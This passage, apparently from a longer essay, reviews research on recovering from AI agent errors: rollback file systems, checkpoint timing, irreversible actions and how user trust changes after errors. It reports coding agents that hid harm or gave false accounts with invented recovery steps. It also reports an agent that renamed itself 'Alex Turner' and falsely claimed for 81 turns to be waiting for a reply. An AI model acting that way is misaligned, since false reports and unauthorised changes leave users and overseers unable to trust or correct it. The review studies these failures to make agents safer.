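Lemkin was luckier than many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome of recovery was known, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, sometimes including invented recovery steps. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately.

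These figures cover only the errors that people report, so they may not represent agents' errors in general. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, and they can't report damage they never notice.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It also saves the state after each command, so the agent can see what changed and return to an earlier state. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. The evidence comes from the system's developers and covers only changes to files, not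 actions that immediately take effect outside the computer, such as sending an email.

Restoring a saved state also doesn't fix a bad plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system designed for this problem, which restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt.

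The failed agents often had enough information to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents or their tools responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it probably leaves out those in which an agent fixed everything. A language model labelled the runs. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. The researchers report no comparison with human labels for the model's judgements about whether restoring the agent would have been enough.

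### Checking before the end

Frequent checks can reduce the work of recovery. Zhou, Roy and colleagues found that people supervising an agent usually looked at the final result, searched the steps for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 20-step task. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 18 steps. If the user checks every five steps, the agent has to redo only three. If the mistake comes at step 18, the agent redoes three steps either way, but a user who has already approved the first 15 steps has to inspect only three to find the mistake, instead of 18.

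Each check takes some of the user's time, so the researchers calculated when to ask for one. Their method adds up the expected time spent checking, searching for the error and redoing work, and places more checks where errors are likely. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. It cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

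The time saved would be smaller with an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The method also assumes that users recognise an error when they see it, so it would not help a physician check a Chinese sentence. Because it minimises time, it treats an error as a step the agent can redo. Checking an irreversible step may be worthwhile even if it makes the task much slower.

Users who are asked for approval too often may stop checking what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper proposes that a prompt should show whether the user can reverse the action and how. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In another 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. If an agent asks about every file it edits,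 the user may approve an important deletion out of habit. A system that can undo edits doesn't need to ask about them, so the user can give more attention to requests about payments and messages.

Agents that use websites and apps may need different help than people do. *Affora* (2026) found that these agents recovered better when the interface explicitly stated how to fix an error, while extra confirmations added work. The tests did not measure how much harm the confirmations might have prevented.

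### What nobody can undo

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. It distinguishes restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Systems that can do the last are the rarest, and often the best anyone can do is make up for the harm:

| What happened | What people can still do | What may remain |
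|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a file | Restore a saved copy | Loss of work done since the copy |
| It paid the wrong person | Ask for a refund | Delay, or a refusal |
| It sent a wrong message | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did first |
| It revealed a password | Change the password | Whatever someone copied before the change |
| A patient took a wrong dose | Get medical advice and treatment | Any lasting harm |

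Speed matters most in the lower rows. A hospital that reaches the patient before the evening dose can prevent a second mistake, although it can't reverse the first.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even make an external error worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may repeat a payment because its restored state has no record of the first one. Banks and shops often block duplicates by giving each request an identifying code, but the agent may word its second request differently, which produces a new code. The rollback must therefore leave the record of payments and messages intact, and the agent must check that record before acting again.

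Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have let it try again, but someone would still have had to change the account name back and explain the message to its recipient.

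### Trust after confident mistakes

People also have to decide whether to use the system again. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They said whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. The questions had made-up premises, so participants could judge the answers only by the score and their experience of the system.

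The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its scores were a good guide. For some participants, however, questions 11 to 15 brought five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more. The remaining 45 questions returned to normal. In a related experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Right judgements, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Right judgements, after question 40 |
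|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After five errors, participants eventually judged the answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet about a fifth less. Since a right judgement won the bet and a wrong one lost it, someone who is right 90% of the time and bets b cents can expect to win

0.9b − 0.1b = 0.8b.

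Betting 5.3 cents wins about 4.2 cents per question, while betting the full 10 would win 8. Even participants who saw no confident errors bet too little to earn the most, so the errors increased caution that was already excessive.

The bets measure trust only indirectly. Someone who was certain that the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents, so a low bet shows that the person doubted their own judgement, including their judgement of whether the confidence score was a good guide. Trust did not recover over 45 questions, but the whole experiment took under seven minutes on average, so it doesn't show what happens over weeks of use.

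Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other.

### Apologies, denials and claimed updates

A system's message after an error can affect people's trust in it even when the message makes no difference to its performance. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to judge an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others were invented or obscure. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better,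 a claim that developers had updated the model, or no message.

After the bad run, trust on a 1-to-7 scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. By the end, people who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had seen no message, and more than participants had trusted it at the start. The promise made little difference. Trust was significantly higher after the apology than after the denial, but only about 0.3 points higher than with no message, according to the reported comparisons. Denial produced the least trust, and some participants found it deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves.

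The update was fictional, and the AI improved equally in every group. The message about the update therefore raised trust without helping participants tell right labels from wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy had stayed at 20%, the same message might have led people to rely on a system that was usually wrong. A company that announces an update should say which errors it fixed and let users test the system on those cases.

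Participants were also more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar shape or animal just after it had labelled an easy, familiar one correctly. Judging a system by its answers on familiar material works when it is about as accurate on unfamiliar material, but a translation system that handles greetings well may still be bad at drug names.

### When should distrust last?

Slow recovery of trust can be reasonable, because a few right answers say little about a system that is supposed to be wrong very rarely. Suppose a user doesn't know whether a system is right 99% or 90% of the time. An error is ten times as likely from the worse system (10% against 1%), while a right answer is only 1.1 times as likely from the better one. If g is the accuracy of the better system and b that of the worse, the number of right answers needed to cancel one error is

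n = ln[(1 − b)/(1 − g)] / ln(g/b).

Here that is about 24. If the choice were between 90% and 60%, three or four would be enough. Distrust should therefore last longer when a task needs a very reliable system, as dosing does.

The formula assumes that the system has not changed and that the user finds out whether each answer was right. If developers have found and fixed the cause, the old errors are weaker evidence against the system. In the betting game, the confident errors stopped after question 15, so continued caution was a mistake in hindsight, but participants couldn't have known that another run of errors wasn't coming. Lemkin had more information, because he knew what Replit had changed. According to Tom's Hardware, he first said he wouldn't trust Replit for further projects, but after the company separated the databases, he described the changes to Fortune as "good, important steps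 on a journey". The separation gave him a reason to worry less about the same accident happening again, but no reason to believe the agent's next statement about backups.

Distrust is also a mistake when it extends to outputs that don't share the cause of the error, or when it leads people to use a worse alternative. A physician who learns about the "clonazepam bridge" error has good reason to send every sentence with medical shorthand to a translator, but much less reason to stop using the system to ask whether a patient is cold. She can also trust the system less and still use it as often, provided someone checks its output.

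After an update, the hospital could retest the system on the sentences it mistranslated, along with a sample of those it translated correctly, because updates can introduce new errors. If bilingual staff find that the system now translates the shorthand correctly and nothing else has got worse, they can start to relax the rule.
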